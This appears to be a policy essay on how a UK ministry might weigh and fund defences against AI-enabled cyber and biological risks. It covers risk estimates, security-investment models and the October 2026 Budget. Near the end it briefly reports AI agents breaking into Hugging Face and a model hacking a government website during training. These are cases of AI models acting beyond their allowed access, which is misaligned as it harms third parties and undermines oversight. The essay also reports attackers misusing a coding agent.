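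The misses could still mean that the superforecasters' risk estimate is much too low. Suppose their 0.38% depended entirely on a kind of progress to which they gave a 10% chance, and that progress has now happened. To be consistent, they would have to raise their estimate to 3.8%, above the AI experts' 3%. A catastrophe would surely require more progress than winning olympiad medals, so the right correction is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. This record gives the ministry another reason to start early on defences that take a long time to build.

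### When one estimate drives the budget

Suppose officials give a 50% chance that the risk of a £500 billion outbreak is 0.01%, and a 50% chance that it is 2%. The mean is 1.005%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher estimate. Replacing the 0.01% with zero would lower the mean only to 1%, but doubling the 2% would almost double it.

Now suppose a £100 million defence would remove a tenth of the risk. Its value depends on which figure they use:

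| Figure for the risk | Value of removing a tenth of it |
|---|---|
| Lower estimate, 0.01% | £5 million |
| Higher estimate, 2% | £1 billion |
| Mean, about 1% | About £500 million |
| Geometric mean of the odds, about 0.14% | About £70 million |

The last row uses the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low estimates much more influence than the ordinary mean does. To calculate it, officials turn each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply the odds together, take the square root (because there are two estimates) and turn the result back into a probability. The ministry should buy the defence if it uses the ordinary mean, but not if it uses the geometric mean.

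The decision depends on how much weight the officials give the 2% estimate. The defence breaks even when the mean is 0.2%, which happens if the higher estimate has a little under a 10% chance of being right. Whether the lower estimate is 0.01% or 0.001% barely changes that threshold. The officials therefore need to agree only on whether the pessimists have at least about a 1-in-10 chance of being right. That is still a judgement, but it's easier to debate in public than a bare probability of catastrophe.

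### Means, medians and "dissolving" the risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, who has a background in health economics, argues that a single average hides what a funder most needs to know. The essay won a $25,000 prize from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Its method borrows from a paper about why we haven't seen any aliens:

1. Bates divided an AI catastrophe into six steps, following a report by Joe Carlsmith. In one step, safe AI turns out to be much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive. In another, the unsafe AI becomes powerful enough to disempower nearly everyone.
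2. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each step was, assuming the earlier ones had happened.
3. A spreadsheet picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

The ordinary mean of the results was 9.65%, but about half of them were below 3%, because the six answers are multiplied together and a single low one makes the product low however high the others are. About 5% of the results were 50% or higher. Bates chose the geometric mean of the odds, which was 1.6%, as the headline figure.

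In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, several readers objected to summarising the results with the geometric mean. If a coin toss decides whether the chance of extinction is 3% or 33%, the chance before the toss is 18%, which is the ordinary mean. They are right that the ordinary mean is the one to use when deciding how much to spend. Most houses never burn down, so the median loss from fire is zero, but fire insurance is still worth something. The ministry can use a median to judge what kind of world it probably lives in, but not to set a budget. Bates granted that the geometric mean might not be the best summary, and said the main point was the spread of the results.

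Bates uses the example of a house to explain why the spread matters. An estate agent warns the buyer that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, so the buyer pays for expensive insurance. A builder then explains that any house wired by an electrician called Smith has a 50% chance of a fire each year, while other houses have about a 1% chance. The buyer should now find out who did the wiring before doing anything else. If it was Smith, the buyer should rewire or sell. Otherwise, cheap insurance is enough. Bates concludes that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

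That advice is sound, but the survey doesn't show which kind of uncertainty an answer reflects. Someone who answers "50%" may think the outcome depends entirely on chance, or may think it equally likely that AI is almost certainly safe or almost certainly deadly. Bates's method doesn't distinguish between these views, although research would help only if the second were right.

The low results may also be largely due to the method. One reader suggested multiplying six random numbers between 10% and 90%, which gives about 1.6% on average and requires no knowledge of AI. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won it, and Silver later accepted that the estimate had been far too low. Silver had probably ignored that a candidate who survives one stage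 is more likely to survive the next. Bates's method has the same weakness because it takes each step's answer from a different person, and the essay acknowledges that the method fails if the steps are connected. When Bates removed extreme answers, the survey estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Losses without a limit

All these averages assume that the loss has some maximum. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman asked what would happen if it didn't. He was writing about climate change, where scientists can't rule out far more warming than they expect. An invented series of disasters shows the problem:

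1% × £10 billion = £100 million

0.2% × £100 billion = £200 million

0.04% × £1 trillion = £400 million

Suppose the first disaster on a list adds £100 million to the expected loss, and each one after it is ten times worse than the one before but only five times less likely. Each disaster then adds twice as much as the one before, so the total keeps growing for as long as anyone can think of a worse disaster to include. Statisticians call this pattern a "fat tail". If each disaster were instead 100 times less likely than the one before, the total would level off at about £111 million.

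Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost everything for a little protection against climate disaster, a result he called the "dismal theorem". He argued that a cost-benefit analysis of such a danger depends heavily on where the analyst stops counting worse cases, and that analysts who leave those cases out may be ignoring most of the problem. He didn't recommend that society spend almost everything it has on protection.

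William Nordhaus, whose climate models relied on the kind of cost-benefit analysis that Weitzman doubted, replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. Extreme outcomes must stay likely enough, the loss of welfare must grow without limit as people approach destitution, and society must be unable to learn and change course in time. The welfare condition is particularly hard to believe because it implies that people would pay any amount to avoid a vanishingly small chance of ruin, when in practice they accept small risks of death for minor conveniences.

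Nordhaus's reply works well for attacks on hospitals, since each year's attacks help officials prepare for the next year's. It is weaker for a superintelligent system that takes control within weeks, because officials would learn from the mistake too late. Weitzman's warning about where analysts stop counting applies to AI either way, since nobody has the data to estimate how quickly AI disasters become less likely as they get worse.

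### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Putting a maximum on the loss doesn't remove the difficulty. If the worst case is the death of all 8 billion people alive, and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth $80 million. Anyone can claim a reduction that small, and a bidder who also counts future generations can claim a much larger benefit.

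Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal hell outweighs anything they give up by believing. They think the same idea strongly influences people who work on AI safety. The comparison is fair to someone who would spend money on a one-in-a-billion chance because the future is so vast. But someone who thinks the risk is 1% isn't making Pascal's argument, even if that estimate is wrong, since people routinely buy insurance against less likely dangers.

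When the chances are as small as one in a billion, the ministry can't be sure that the programme would help at all, because no forecaster can tell one in a billion from two in a billion. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to prepare for an engineered one might let a virus escape, and if the chance of that is two in a billion, the programme does more harm than good.

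## Whether defensive spending reduces the risk

Even if the ministry is certain that a danger is terrible, spending money on it is justified only if the money changes what happens. If a £50 million programme does not change the chance of an outbreak, the country faces the same risk with £50 million less to deal with it. Jones's formula for AI safety spending includes how effective the spending is, but Jones had to guess that value.

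### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have a standard way of asking how much computer security is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that wants to protect some information, such as a list of customers. Their model has four quantities:

- L is the loss from a break-in, multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one.
- v is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.
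- z is the extra money the company spends.
- S(z, v) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after that spending. Each extra pound lowers it, but by less than the pound before, and no amount of money brings it to zero.

The company should choose the spending that gives the largest net benefit:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should therefore stop when the last pound reduces the expected loss by exactly one pound.

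Suppose a break-in would cost a group of hospitals £1 billion, somebody is sure to attempt one, and the chance of success is v / (1 + z/£10 million). The first £10 million then halves the chance, and £20 million cuts it to a third. The best amount to spend is:

z = £10 million × (√(100v) − 1)

| Initial chance of a break-in | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
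| 1% | £10 million | £0 | 1% |
| 4% | £40 million | £10 million | 2% |
| 10% | £100 million | £21.6 million | 3.2% |
| 50% | £500 million | £60.7 million | 7.1% |

If the hospitals have a 1% chance of losing £1 billion, the first pound they spend on defence reduces their expected loss by exactly £1 and every later pound reduces it by less, so they should spend nothing. The same is true if the chance is 10% but the defence is ten times less effective, so that halving the chance costs £100 million.

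Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of formulas, including this one, the best spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. When the initial chance is 10%, that ceiling is about £37 million. The best amount can be lower than the ceiling. If hospitals spent £37 million, their total cost, including the remaining expected loss, would be about £58 million, compared with £53 million if they spent £21.6 million. For the example's formula, the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

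The second family of formulas implies that very weak systems may not be worth protecting. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, the company should spend nothing if the chance of a break-in is below about 10% or above about 70%. At the high end, they have in mind something like a business secret that too many people already know. Similarly, a hospital with a scanner too old for any affordable software to protect would do better to disconnect it from the network.

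### Where the ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every formula that meets their assumptions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that some formulas meeting all the assumptions call for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition about smoothness can bring the share close to 100%.

The counterexamples involve defences that can remove a threat completely at a finite cost. If each extra pound reduces the risk nearly as much as the one before until the threat is gone, there is no reason to stop early. A £95 million repair that eliminates an expected loss of £100 million is worth buying, even though it costs 95% of that loss.

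Fixed costs can also push the best level of spending above the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has some security staff and equipment, so even a small extra sum does some good. Suppose instead that the hospitals in the 10% example have to spend £20 million replacing old machines before any other measure works. The best total is then £41.6 million, or about 42% of the expected loss. This is still worth spending, because it cuts the hospitals' total cost, including the remaining expected loss, from £100 million to about £73 million. Dividing a hospital network may also require a large initial outlay, since an intruder can go around a half-finished barrier.

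The model also excludes catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb assume a company that cares only about its average loss. They don't intend the model for national assets or for losses so large that the owner would pay more than the average loss to avoid them. A finance minister therefore can't use the 37% figure to reject spending on defences against engineered pandemics.

Willemson sees no reason to assume that either family of formulas describes real defences, even for ordinary computer security. The ministry would have to find out how its own defences behave before relying on the model.

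### Safer AI can mean more AI

The Gordon–Loeb model takes the danger as given. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets a company choose how much AI to use and how much to spend on security at the same time. Using more AI makes the company more productive, but also gives intruders more ways in. The company maximises:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is the amount of AI the company uses, d is its security spending, θ is the AI system's capability, and μ is how well prepared the company is to use it. The first term is the gain in productivity, and the second subtracts the cost of reorganising the work. The third is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the damage. The damage depends on λ, which is lower if the company has good controls on what its AI systems can access.

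In the model, a more capable AI system also makes a break-in more damaging. Choi limits this claim to companies that give more capable systems wider access to their records and more power to act, without controls to match. A 2026 survey found that 74% of organisations give AI agents more privileges than they need.

The best security spending is again zero when the danger is small enough, here when λθ is 1 or less. In the model, better AI can lead a company to use less of it. In Choi's illustration for healthcare, λ is 2 because data breaches there cost about twice the average. When the AI's capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the best amount of AI to use falls from 1.5 to 1.0. With no security risk, it would be 4. These numbers illustrate the model and aren't estimates for real hospitals.

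Now suppose the ministry pays for better controls, which cut λ from 2 to 1. By Choi's formulas, the hospital would increase its use of AI from 1.0 to about 2.2 and slightly reduce its own security spending. The expected loss from break-ins would rise from 2.0 to about 3.1, because there would be so much more AI to break into. The hospital would be better off overall, but the ministry would have failed if its aim was to reduce the damage from break-ins. The expected loss would fall below its original level only if the controls cut λ to below about 0.3.

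This effect would disappear if the hospital's use of AI stayed the same, so the ministry should find out how people will use a safer system before it counts the safety benefits.

### When attackers choose another target

Attackers can also undo the effect of a defence by switching to undefended targets. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) cites evidence of this displacement. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists turned from hijackings towards kidnappings. As governments and armies protected themselves better, terrorists attacked more businesses and private individuals.

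In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2007) considers a government that has to divide a budget among several sites against an attacker who chooses where to strike. Defending one site reduces the expected loss there but increases it at the others, because an attack on them becomes more likely. As Mathews and Lowenberg explain, Powell's solution is a minimax rule, which makes the worst outcome as mild as possible.

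Suppose an attack would cost a large hospital £50 million or a small one £30 million, and each £1 million spent defending a hospital lowers its loss by £2 million. The attacker sees the defences and attacks the hospital that would lose the most.

| How the ministry spends £20 million | Loss at the large hospital if attacked | Loss at the small hospital if attacked | What the attacker achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
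| Nothing on either | £50 million | £30 million | £50 million |
| All on the large hospital | £10 million | £30 million | £30 million |
| £15 million on the large, £5 million on the small | £20 million | £20 million | £20 million |

The ministry should spend the first £10 million on the large hospital, to reduce its loss to £30 million. After that, spending more on the large hospital alone achieves nothing, because the attacker will choose the small one, so the ministry has to protect both.

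The calculation assumes that the attacker wants to cause the losses the government most wants to avoid, but their priorities may differ. Mathews and Lowenberg find that a government that knows which of two targets a terrorist prefers should guard that one more heavily, even if the government values the other more. They also consider attacks that are expensive to carry out. Strong enough defences can then make the attacker give up, so the possibility of displacing attacks to other targets is not a complete objection to guarding individual sites.

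A government may know which of its sites are weak when attackers don't. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell points out that spending heavily on a weak site makes it safer, but may also reveal to attackers that it was weak.

### Defences that protect every target

Defences that cover every site avoid most of these problems. Powell's first paper includes intelligence, border controls and operations against terrorist groups, which protect all the sites at once if they succeed. Their value relative to guarding sites one at a time grows with the number of possible targets.

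Suppose a ministry is protecting 100 identical hospitals and an attacker will strike one of them. Spending £1 million to lower the loss at one hospital by £2 million saves nothing, because the attacker will pick another. To be sure of saving £2 million, the ministry has to spend £1 million at every hospital, or £100 million. If a single measure, such as a repair to software they all use, lowered the loss at every hospital by £2 million, it would be worth spending up to £2 million on it, whether there were 100 hospitals or 1,000. The ministry wouldn't need to know which hospital the attacker would choose.

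*Ecology of Terror Defense* compares terrorists' capacity to accumulated pollution. A government can try to limit new capacity, as it would limit a factory's emissions, and to reduce what has already built up. Against ransomware, that could mean arresting the people who write it and seizing the servers they use.

Leaving each target to defend itself can be very wasteful. *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2012) analyses two defenders facing an attacker who strikes the weaker one. Each tries to be better protected than the other, and in theory this competition uses up most of the value of what they are protecting. They do better on average if they form an alliance. Two hospitals that outbid each other for the same security specialists might face a similar problem.

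Displacement may matter less for AI-assisted attacks than for terrorism. Powell's attacker has to choose a target, but criminals with cheap AI agents might attack every hospital on the same night. In that case, protecting the large hospital wouldn't put the small one at greater risk, because the small one would be attacked anyway. An accident caused by a faulty update doesn't move to a softer target either. Powell similarly distinguishes bioterrorism, where the attacker responds to defences, from natural disease, which doesn't respond to them.

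### Finding flaws and fixing them

The offence–defence balance refers to whether attacking or defending is easier at a given level of effort. For AI and computer security, it depends largely on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws that AI finds.

AI has made flaws easier to find. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11. The systems were better at finding flaws than at fixing them, and somebody still has to check each repair, send it out and install it. The hospitals hit by WannaCry had fallen behind on installing repairs.

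Suppose an AI tool finds 100 flaws a month in a hospital's software and the staff can fix 40. The backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 60 a month, and criminals with a similar tool may find the same ones. Spending another £1 million on finding flaws would only add to the backlog. The money would do more good if it paid for people to install repairs, or for systems that install them automatically.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on how fast the target makes repairs, and the evidence on which side benefits more overall is poor. Choi cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got the company's coding agent to automate major stages of the work. The campaign shows that AI can help attackers, but when a defender uses AI to prevent a break-in, there is no comparable incident to report. AISI's simulated networks had no human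 defenders, so those results mainly measure what AI can do for attackers.

### Results and activity

A security programme can easily count the flaws it found, the staff it trained and the DNA orders it screened. But these counts measure activity, and the ministry is paying for outcomes, such as fewer cancelled hospital operations. If a programme blocks twice as many emails as last year, it may have improved, or criminals may have sent twice as many.

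A trial at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, shows that a defensive programme can be carried out and still have little effect. Over eight months, researchers sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees and gave some of those who fell for them training on the spot. They reported in 2025 that the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7% lower than that of untrained employees. A count of completed courses would not have shown how small this effect was. The researchers could measure it because they assigned people to the training at random and then recorded whether they clicked.

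Comparisons without a control group are much weaker. According to IBM figures that Choi cites, 97% of organisations that reported an AI-related security incident lacked proper controls on access to their AI. To tell whether the controls help, the ministry would also need the figure for organisations without an incident. If 97% of those lacked controls too, that would suggest the controls made no difference.

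Outcomes are hardest to measure for catastrophes, because decades may pass without an engineered pandemic whether or not the defence works. A ministry can still test the steps by which a defence is meant to reduce the risk. It can time how long a hospital takes to restore its records, or place disguised orders for dangerous sequences with DNA companies and count how many they catch.

Researchers led by Microsoft did something close to the second test. They used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer in ways that DNA-order screening software might not recognise, and many of the designs got through. The software's makers then improved it, and the researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that the improved version caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is much better evidence than a count of screened orders, because it shows that a particular effort made the defence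 stronger, though it doesn't show how much the chance of an attack fell. A determined buyer might go to a company that doesn't screen orders, which is displacement again, so the benefit depends heavily on how many companies screen.

### Defences that help attackers or alarm rivals

Some defensive work creates new dangers. To test the DNA-screening software, the researchers had to design toxins that could evade it, and those designs could have helped a criminal. They limited access to the most sensitive details and worked with the software's makers on improvements before publishing. The same approach suits tools that find flaws in software, because giving the makers the results first gives defenders a head start. The head start helps only if the makers use it to fix the flaws, and the tools can't help the hospitals unless they are released from the laboratory.

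A defence can also look like preparation for an attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that such fears are worst when attacking is easier than defending and countries cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

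A government team that uses AI to search for flaws in foreign-made software may want to protect its own country's hospitals, but a rival government can't see the team's motives and may respond by building up its own hacking force. The added danger from that force could outweigh the protection the team provides.

That objection applies to only some defences. A rival has little reason to fear offline backups or stocks of vaccine. Even the team searching for software flaws could reassure others by reporting what it finds to the software's makers, since a flaw can't be used in an attack once people have installed the fix. A rival might believe this reassurance because the team's government would have to give up the chance to use those flaws for spying.

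### The climber and the chalk

A more radical objection is that AI safety work could succeed for a while and still make an eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

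The version of their argument that allows for some uncertainty has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
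4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't provide AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and accept that the conclusion seems highly implausible. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't make them more dangerous. They also don't object to developing a treatment for a virus that an AI system is about to release.

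Safety work might prevent a failure or only delay it, and its effect on the number of deaths depends on which it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure today would kill 1 million people and one in 20 years would kill 10 million. If safety work only postpones the failure by 20 years, 9 million more people die. But if it also cuts the chance that the failure ever happens to 5%, the expected number of deaths falls from 1 million to 500,000, which is 5% of 10 million.

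Cappelen and colleagues doubt that defensive spending can prevent AI disasters for ever. Safety relies on people, regulators and off switches, all of which sometimes fail. It also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI improves safety measures as fast as the danger grows, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect failures if people keep building more powerful AI indefinitely, but weaker reasons to think a failure is certain, since people might stop or find a level of AI they can manage.

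Another reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If the village is saved, the first successful attack is the much larger one on the town, but saving the village still saves 2,000 lives if the other two attacks will happen anyway. They accept this, but respond that an early disaster might make later ones less likely, for instance if it leads the town to improve its security.

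That response fits badly with their reply to those who suggest that people could learn from AI failures. They say that people and organisations probably learn too slowly to keep up. If so, an early disaster wouldn't prevent later ones. The climber would break her ankle, recover and climb again, so withholding the chalk would achieve very little.

People can also limit the damage an AI disaster would do. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would help much in the worst case, because nobody can bring back the dead, and they worry that protection might encourage developers to move faster. But they concede that some protection could be a good idea, and compare it to handles fixed to a rock face. A climber would get higher with the handles, but could grab them during a fall.

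Their argument is therefore most useful for distinguishing between kinds of safety spending. Hospital backups limit the damage and do little to make AI more powerful. Research that makes AI agents reliable enough to run a hospital's records also makes AI more powerful, and the calculation from Choi's model shows how this could increase the expected damage even when nobody makes a mistake. The research may still be worth funding for the good the agents would do, but the ministry shouldn't assume that it lowers the risk. The bid to test new models could lower the risk if the tests lead developers to hold back dangerous models, or raise it if they mainly reassure customers and help to sell more powerful AI.

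## Who has paid, and the reasons they gave

British taxpayers pay for the government's AI safety tests, and they will also pay for the new defences in the October 2026 Budget. If the tests help a developer sell more AI, it seems fair to ask the developer to pay for them. There are good arguments for using public money, but they don't cover everything a government might buy.

### Why the market buys too little protection

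A developer bears only part of the harm it may cause, and economists call the part that falls on other people an externality. Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million and lowers the chance of a £10 billion loss by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth £100 million to the country. But a developer with £1 billion of assets can't lose more than that, so to the developer it is worth at most £10 million. A developer that cares only about its own losses won't buy it. Courts can make developers pay for some of the harm to others, but only up to what they own, and only if the victims can work out whose model was involved.

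Another problem is that many defences protect people who didn't pay for them. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out from its benefits and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Early warning of a new virus comes close. Suppose a network for sampling sewage costs £50 million and is worth £1 million to each of 200 hospitals. Together they would gain £200 million, but no hospital will spend £50 million to gain £1 million, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A government can solve this by taxing everyone to buy the network.

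Externalities are a reason to charge developers, whereas public goods are a reason to charge everyone who benefits. Neither argument fits a hospital's backups very well, because they mostly protect its own patients. A private hospital should therefore normally pay for them itself, although its neighbours also benefit if it can stay open.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that dangers such as new biological threats need "a society-wide response" and that no company can deal with them alone, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. He is right that an AI company can't run a country's vaccine programme, but that doesn't mean it shouldn't help to pay for one.

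### Taxing developers or chips

General taxation provides a steady income and doesn't require officials to work out who caused a danger. But it lets developers ignore the risks they create, and defences have to compete with ordinary medical treatment for money. A levy on developers avoids both problems and has precedents. The United States, for example, long charged oil companies a few cents a barrel to pay for cleaning up oil spills.

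Chips are almost as easy to count as barrels. If companies bought £3 billion of AI chips a year for use in Britain (an invented figure), a 2% levy would raise £60 million. But it would tax a chip used to read hospital scans at the same rate as one used to train the most dangerous model. A levy on developers could instead depend on their models' safety test results, which would reward caution but also give developers a reason to dispute every result. Neither levy would apply to a foreign developer that releases open-weight models, even if criminals used those models against British hospitals.

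Jones ends his paper on AI safety spending by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies whether a developer that devotes more computing power to safety research should take that power from its customers or from research that makes AI more capable. The model concerns computing power, but a chip tax raises the same question. The tax would fall mainly on customers if it applied to chips that serve them, and it would slow capability research if it applied to chips that train new models.

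In the model, a developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At that rate, it takes at most 18 months to build AI that outperforms the best human experts. The chance that people lose control of AI along the way is 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator wants to lower that chance without taking more than a fixed amount of service from customers or delaying any advance by more than 12 months.

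Taking computing power from capability research delays new models, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each advance, but people also spend longer living with each dangerous model, and customers wait longer for the finished AI and for the chips that capability research will then no longer need.

The cheaper source therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use once development ends. If they could use all of them, their share would rise from 45% to 95%, and delay would cost them a lot. If they could use none, it would stay at 45%. Gan finds that the answer changes at 63.5%, which means customers would have to be able to use about 37% of the freed chips:

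(63.5 − 45) ÷ 50 = 0.37

Customers are the cheaper source above that level, but below it capability research should contribute too. Gan also cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that went to capability research, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every freed chip.

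Extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% when customers lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received during development. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better.

A finance ministry can't set a levy from these percentages. Gan describes them as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, and the assumption that safety research works this well is as untested as the one in Jones's formula. The model is more useful for showing that two levies could raise the same sum but affect the danger differently. Governments might be able to charge different rates for training and running models, because cloud companies can see which a customer is doing. Safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, so exempting it would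 tempt developers to relabel their work.

Relying on developers to set aside computing power voluntarily is risky because they can change their plans. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far for research on controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years. It disbanded the team leading that research less than a year later.

The most sensible arrangement is probably to charge developers for the tests their models make necessary and to pay for sewage sampling and vaccines through general taxation, since those also protect people from natural disease. Britain has so far paid for both through general taxation, with some voluntary help from companies.

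### From "Safety" to "Security"

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. He also said its work wouldn't change.

The institute's new name changed the justification for its spending more than it changed the work. "Safety" covers harm that nobody intended, while "security" usually suggests that somebody intends harm. Voters who would not pay to study the inner workings of a chatbot do expect protection from criminals, so spending on security is easier to defend to them. Yet in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research into making AI systems behave as intended, which is safety research in the old sense.

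The institute's budget did not grow at first after its change of name. In the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, the institute received £240 million, which the UK government listed as part of a "funding boost" for research. But DSIT, the science and technology department, had given the institute £66 million for 2025/26, and its later spending plans give the institute £60 million in each of the next four years, about 9% less than in 2025/26 even before inflation.

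Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and using AI. It did not come from the defence budget. The same settlement included up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies, more than twice as much as for the institute. The settlement described the institute's job as understanding what advanced AI systems can do, how they affect society and how to reduce the risks. This is closest to a justification based on AI capabilities, although no particular test result prompted the funding.

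### Adding up the October 2026 Budget

The government announced a much larger set of defences on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these sums:

- £165 million for biosecurity, made up of £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures.
- £120 million more for AISI.
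- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy.
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks. This includes a £25 million fund for companies with new ideas.

These come to £415 million, but news reports gave several other totals.

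| Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £300 million for the lab | £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in help from AI companies |
| More than £415 million | The four defences listed above |
| More than £600 million | Those defences, plus support for British AI companies, chip design, research on jobs and local projects |
| More than £700 million | All of that, plus £20 million more for buying British AI research and a £60 million fund for government AI projects |

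The £700 million figure comes from *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Quoting it as spending on AI security overstates that spending by about £285 million. Arab 48's *بريطانيا تنشئ مختبرًا للأمن البيولوجي بدعم من "أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك"* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it describes the whole package of nearly £600 million as protection against cyber and biological risks.

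The Budget document complicates the sum further. Professional Security (2026), a trade magazine, quotes £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The £154 million can't contain the Cyber Shield, the vulnerability centre and the new unit, because those add up to £170 million. If it contains only the Shield and the centre, with £24 million left for something else, the total for defence is:

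£165 million + £120 million + £154 million + £40 million = £479 million

If the £154 million is separate from both, the total is £609 million. The smaller figure seems more likely, because the larger one would mean the government left £154 million of new cyber spending out of its own announcement.

The Treasury did not say what period the £120 million covers. The money would triple AISI's £60 million a year if spent in one year, but add only two-thirds if spread over three.

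### The reasons for the new British money

The Treasury justified the spending mainly as a way to build general resilience. It argued that Britain can gain from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses are "resilient to cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". It presented economic growth as a further benefit, since resilience would give investors the confidence to build in Britain. The Treasury gave no probability for any of the threats and no estimate of how far the money would reduce them.

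The £65 million for disease surveillance and countermeasures is the easiest part to defend on that ground, since surveillance has everyday uses. The biosecurity lab could also help in a natural outbreak, but nobody has shown that a new institution is the best way to spend £100 million on preparing for one. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the government had yet to explain much of the lab's remit.

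The agentic security unit has a different justification because its purpose is to deal with incidents, and several had occurred by the time of the Budget. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website during training, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. Neither case involved a hostile state or a criminal, so the security unit will handle harm that people would once have called a safety problem.

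### What the PHP shutdowns can explain

In October 2026 Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security company Calif, used OpenAI's systems to help find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline until they could repair them. Paul reports in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* that the shutdown affected 32 British government services. When Eastern Eye described the flaw, nobody had reported a successful attack that used it.

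The government announced its AI package two days later, so it would be easy to assume that the shutdowns caused the spending. The dates count against this:

- In April, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, had already announced plans for the Cyber Shield, as Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports.
- In July, a government paper put AI and cyberattacks at the centre of the national resilience plan, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026).
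- Before the Budget, techUK had asked the government to give AISI more money.
- On 12 October, ministers promised better cyber defences and preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, as WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports.

The shutdowns may still have affected the size of the package or how ministers presented it. The order of events can't show whether they did, but a draft of the Budget from before 22 October would help.

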